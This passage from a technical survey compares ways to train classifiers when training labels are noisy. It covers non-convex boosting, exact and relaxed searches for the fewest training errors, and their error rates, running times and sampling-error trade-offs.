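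| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

Both non-convex algorithms, BrownBoost and RobustBoost, require a target error rate, which is roughly the share of cases to leave misclassified. At 10% label noise, a target of 8% gave both algorithms a 40% training error against the true labels. A target of 12% gave 14% for BrownBoost and 0% for RobustBoost. Cheamanunkul and colleagues therefore obtained the results in the table by starting the target at zero and raising it whenever training stalled.

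The gains on real data were smaller. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. On the full training set of Satimage, a satellite dataset, the area without added noise was 0.983 for both convex methods and 0.977 and 0.976 for the two non-convex ones. With 20% noise, it was 0.968 and 0.970 for the convex methods and 0.975 and 0.972 for the non-convex ones. The paper states that both non-convex methods beat boosting with the logistic loss in every setting, but its results for Satimage without added noise contradict this.

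### Searching for the fewest errors

An exact search can avoid local minima. The usual formulation gives each training case a variable that is 1 if the classifier may misclassify the case and 0 if it must classify the case correctly with a margin of at least 1. The solver minimises the number of ones plus a penalty on the weights. Choi, Cepeda and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties*, point out that allowing fractional values for these variables essentially produces the hinge loss.

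They compared this search with the hinge loss on two Gaussian clusters, using 100 training cases and 3 to 30 features. In one version, 10% of the training cases formed a tight group far out on the wrong side. The test cases had no outliers. The last column gives the time to fit and compare all the candidate models with 30 features.

| Method | Error, no outliers | Error, clustered outliers | Time |
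|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes rule | 15.9% | 15.9% | – |
| Hinge loss | 17.9% | 27.5% | 0.9 seconds |
| 0-1 search | 18.8% | 19.7% | 3,583 seconds |
| Convex relaxation | 18.2% | 21.7% | 39 seconds |

The search had a limit of three minutes per fit, so it didn't always find the best solution. In separate tests with at least 200 cases, it never finished within ten minutes. The relaxation in the last row is Choi and colleagues' own method, which approximates the 0-1 problem more closely than the hinge loss does. Its running time grows slowly with the number of cases but quickly with the number of features.

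On five real data sets, with up to 30% of training labels flipped, no method was consistently best. Without flipped labels, the average error was 20.8% for the hinge loss and 22.7% for the relaxation. With 30% flipped, it was 29.9% and 30.1%. Choi and colleagues recommend training a classifier with each and choosing between them on held-out cases.

The algorithm in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) looks for a linear boundary with the fewest training errors. It checks every boundary that passes through D of the N training cases, where D is the number of features, in time of order N^(D+1). If the data have no special alignments, one of these boundaries achieves the fewest errors, once the cases on the boundary itself count as correct. With 150 cases and three features, there are 551,300 boundaries, and the search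 takes about 1.2 seconds. He and Little estimate that the branch-and-bound method in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification* (Nguyen and Sanner, 2013) would take about 317 years on the same problem in the worst case. But with 1,000 cases and ten features, the number of boundaries to check rises to about 2.6 × 10²³.

He and Little ran the exact search on six real data sets with two to six features. In cross-validation, its test accuracy was higher than logistic regression's on all six and higher than the SVM's on five. Most gains were about one to three percentage points, often no larger than the variation between test folds. On one data set, it beat logistic regression by 3.4 points in training but only 0.8 in testing, so part of the training gain was overfitting. An approximate version for larger data sets beat both methods on seven of eight data sets, in one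 case by 10 points.

Exact search over richer scores takes even longer. *Deep-ICE*, by He, Miao and Little, gives an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of K units. With N cases and D features, its worst-case time is of order N^(DK+1). With three features and two hidden units, doubling the number of cases multiplies that time by 128.

Even if minimising the training error took no computation, it could increase sampling error. In the Gaussian example with one ignored feature, a classifier with weight ratio t disagrees with the Bayes rule on a share t/π of cases. On n training cases, chance alone can make their error rates differ by about √(t/(πn)). If the log-odds are linear, the true difference is proportional to t², so minimising the training error can leave t of order n^(−1/3), which adds error of order n^(−2/3). Logistic regression's extra error is only of order 1/n. Under constant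 label noise, the true difference is proportional to t, and minimising the training error adds less error than logistic regression does, of order 1/n rather than 1/√n.
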